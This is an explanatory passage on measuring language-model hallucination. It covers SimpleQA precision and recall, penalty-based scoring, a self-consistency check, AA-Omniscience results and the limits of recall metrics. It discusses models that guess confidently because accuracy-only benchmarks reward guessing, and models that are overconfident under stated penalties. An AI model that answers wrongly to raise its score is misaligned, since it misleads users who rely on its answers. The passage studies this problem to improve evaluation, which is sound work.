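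The 2026 paper gives results for two OpenAI models: GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, and the older o4-mini, which almost never does. GPT-5-mini has a precision of 16.0/36.8, or 0.43, and a recall of 0.16, so its $F_1$ is 0.23. The last row shows GPT-5-mini's results after it was instructed that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
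|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy, which here is the same as recall, than the more cautious GPT-5-mini, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini attempted an additional 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was correct, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

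$F_1$ also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues note that guessing always helps if the model is more than 50% sure, but the threshold is actually lower. A guess that is correct with probability $q$ adds $2q$ on average to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, while an abstention adds only 1 to the denominator. Over many questions, guessing therefore raises $F_1$ whenever $q$ is above about half the current $F_1$. For GPT-5-mini this threshold is about 12%. Its extra answers were correct about 9% of the time, so its $F_1$ fell slightly.

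### Does scoring by accuracy cause hallucinations?

When a benchmark measures accuracy, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this causes hallucinations to persist after chat tuning.

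Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and tell the model how many. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error $-t/(1-t)$, then an answer with probability $q$ of being correct has an expected score of

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

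The 2026 paper tests how scoring affects a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table shows the results for four leading models, with precision calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Recall with check | Precision with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
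| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

The check raised precision and lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. With no penalty, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The models were also overconfident. Without the check, each would have scored higher by never answering when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points.

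The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a more cautious model, but it doesn't test whether accuracy scores made models less cautious. Some evidence suggests that the influence of accuracy scores is limited. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. All of these models' developers had the same access to accuracy scores, so at least one was willing to accept a much lower accuracy.

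The research group Epoch AI draws the opposite conclusion from these differences. When some models are more willing to answer than others, accuracy no longer shows how much they know. Since August 2026, Epoch has therefore told models that wrong answers aren't penalized and asked for their best guess. Abstentions fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. This is a reasonable way to measure recall alone, and it meets the demand that models be told the scoring rule. But it can't show whether a model abstains when it should.

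Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so tests that don't state the scoring rule are closer to normal use. The right penalty also depends on the situation, since inventing an expansion of an acronym does less harm than misstating how many people a lift can hold. Sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstained leaves out answers hedged with phrases such as "I would guess", which may be the most useful kind.

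### Results for 2026 models

AA-Omniscience, a newer test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers. It uses hard questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, the best models scored only slightly above zero. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 44.

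Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Its precision on the questions it answered in full was about 0.87, and its recall was 0.79.

The same page ranks models by "hallucination rate", the share of errors among all the questions that a model does not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. Fable 5.2's rate, by the same arithmetic, is a little over half. A low rate does not imply high precision, because precision depends on how much a model has learned as well as on how often it abstains when it lacks the answer. A model that answers 2% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 8% gets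 nearly 8% of the questions wrong, so its precision is only about 0.2.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### What recall can mean

Factual recall is always measured on a sample of the true statements. SimpleQA, for example, measures the share of its questions that a model answers correctly in one attempt.

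Wei and colleagues required each of those questions to have one answer that shouldn't change over time and that two people had reached independently. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty, so even a perfect model might not reach a recall of 1. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of them, so the set probably favours facts that appear often in training text.

They also kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, which lowers recall considerably. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the draft questions and 20% of the time on the other half, so its recall is 55%. If four of its own answers decide which questions stay, about a third of the easy half and almost all of the hard half remain, and the same model's recall on the final set is about 38%. Artificial Analysis likewise removed questions that had become too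 easy from AA-Omniscience, so a recall of 0.79 on that set doesn't estimate the share of all facts, or even of all useful facts, that the model can state.

Long answers have no fixed set of questions to score, but they can be split into single claims that are each checked. Precision is then the share of claims that are supported, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by a chosen number $K$, with a maximum of 1. With $K$ at 20, a biography with 18 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.75. Any true claim counts toward this recall, so 20 trivial facts about a person would score 1. *FactCorrector* (2026), which sets $K$ to the median number of claims, therefore also reports comprehensiveness, the share of expected facts that an answer covers. A person or program has to decide which facts to expect.
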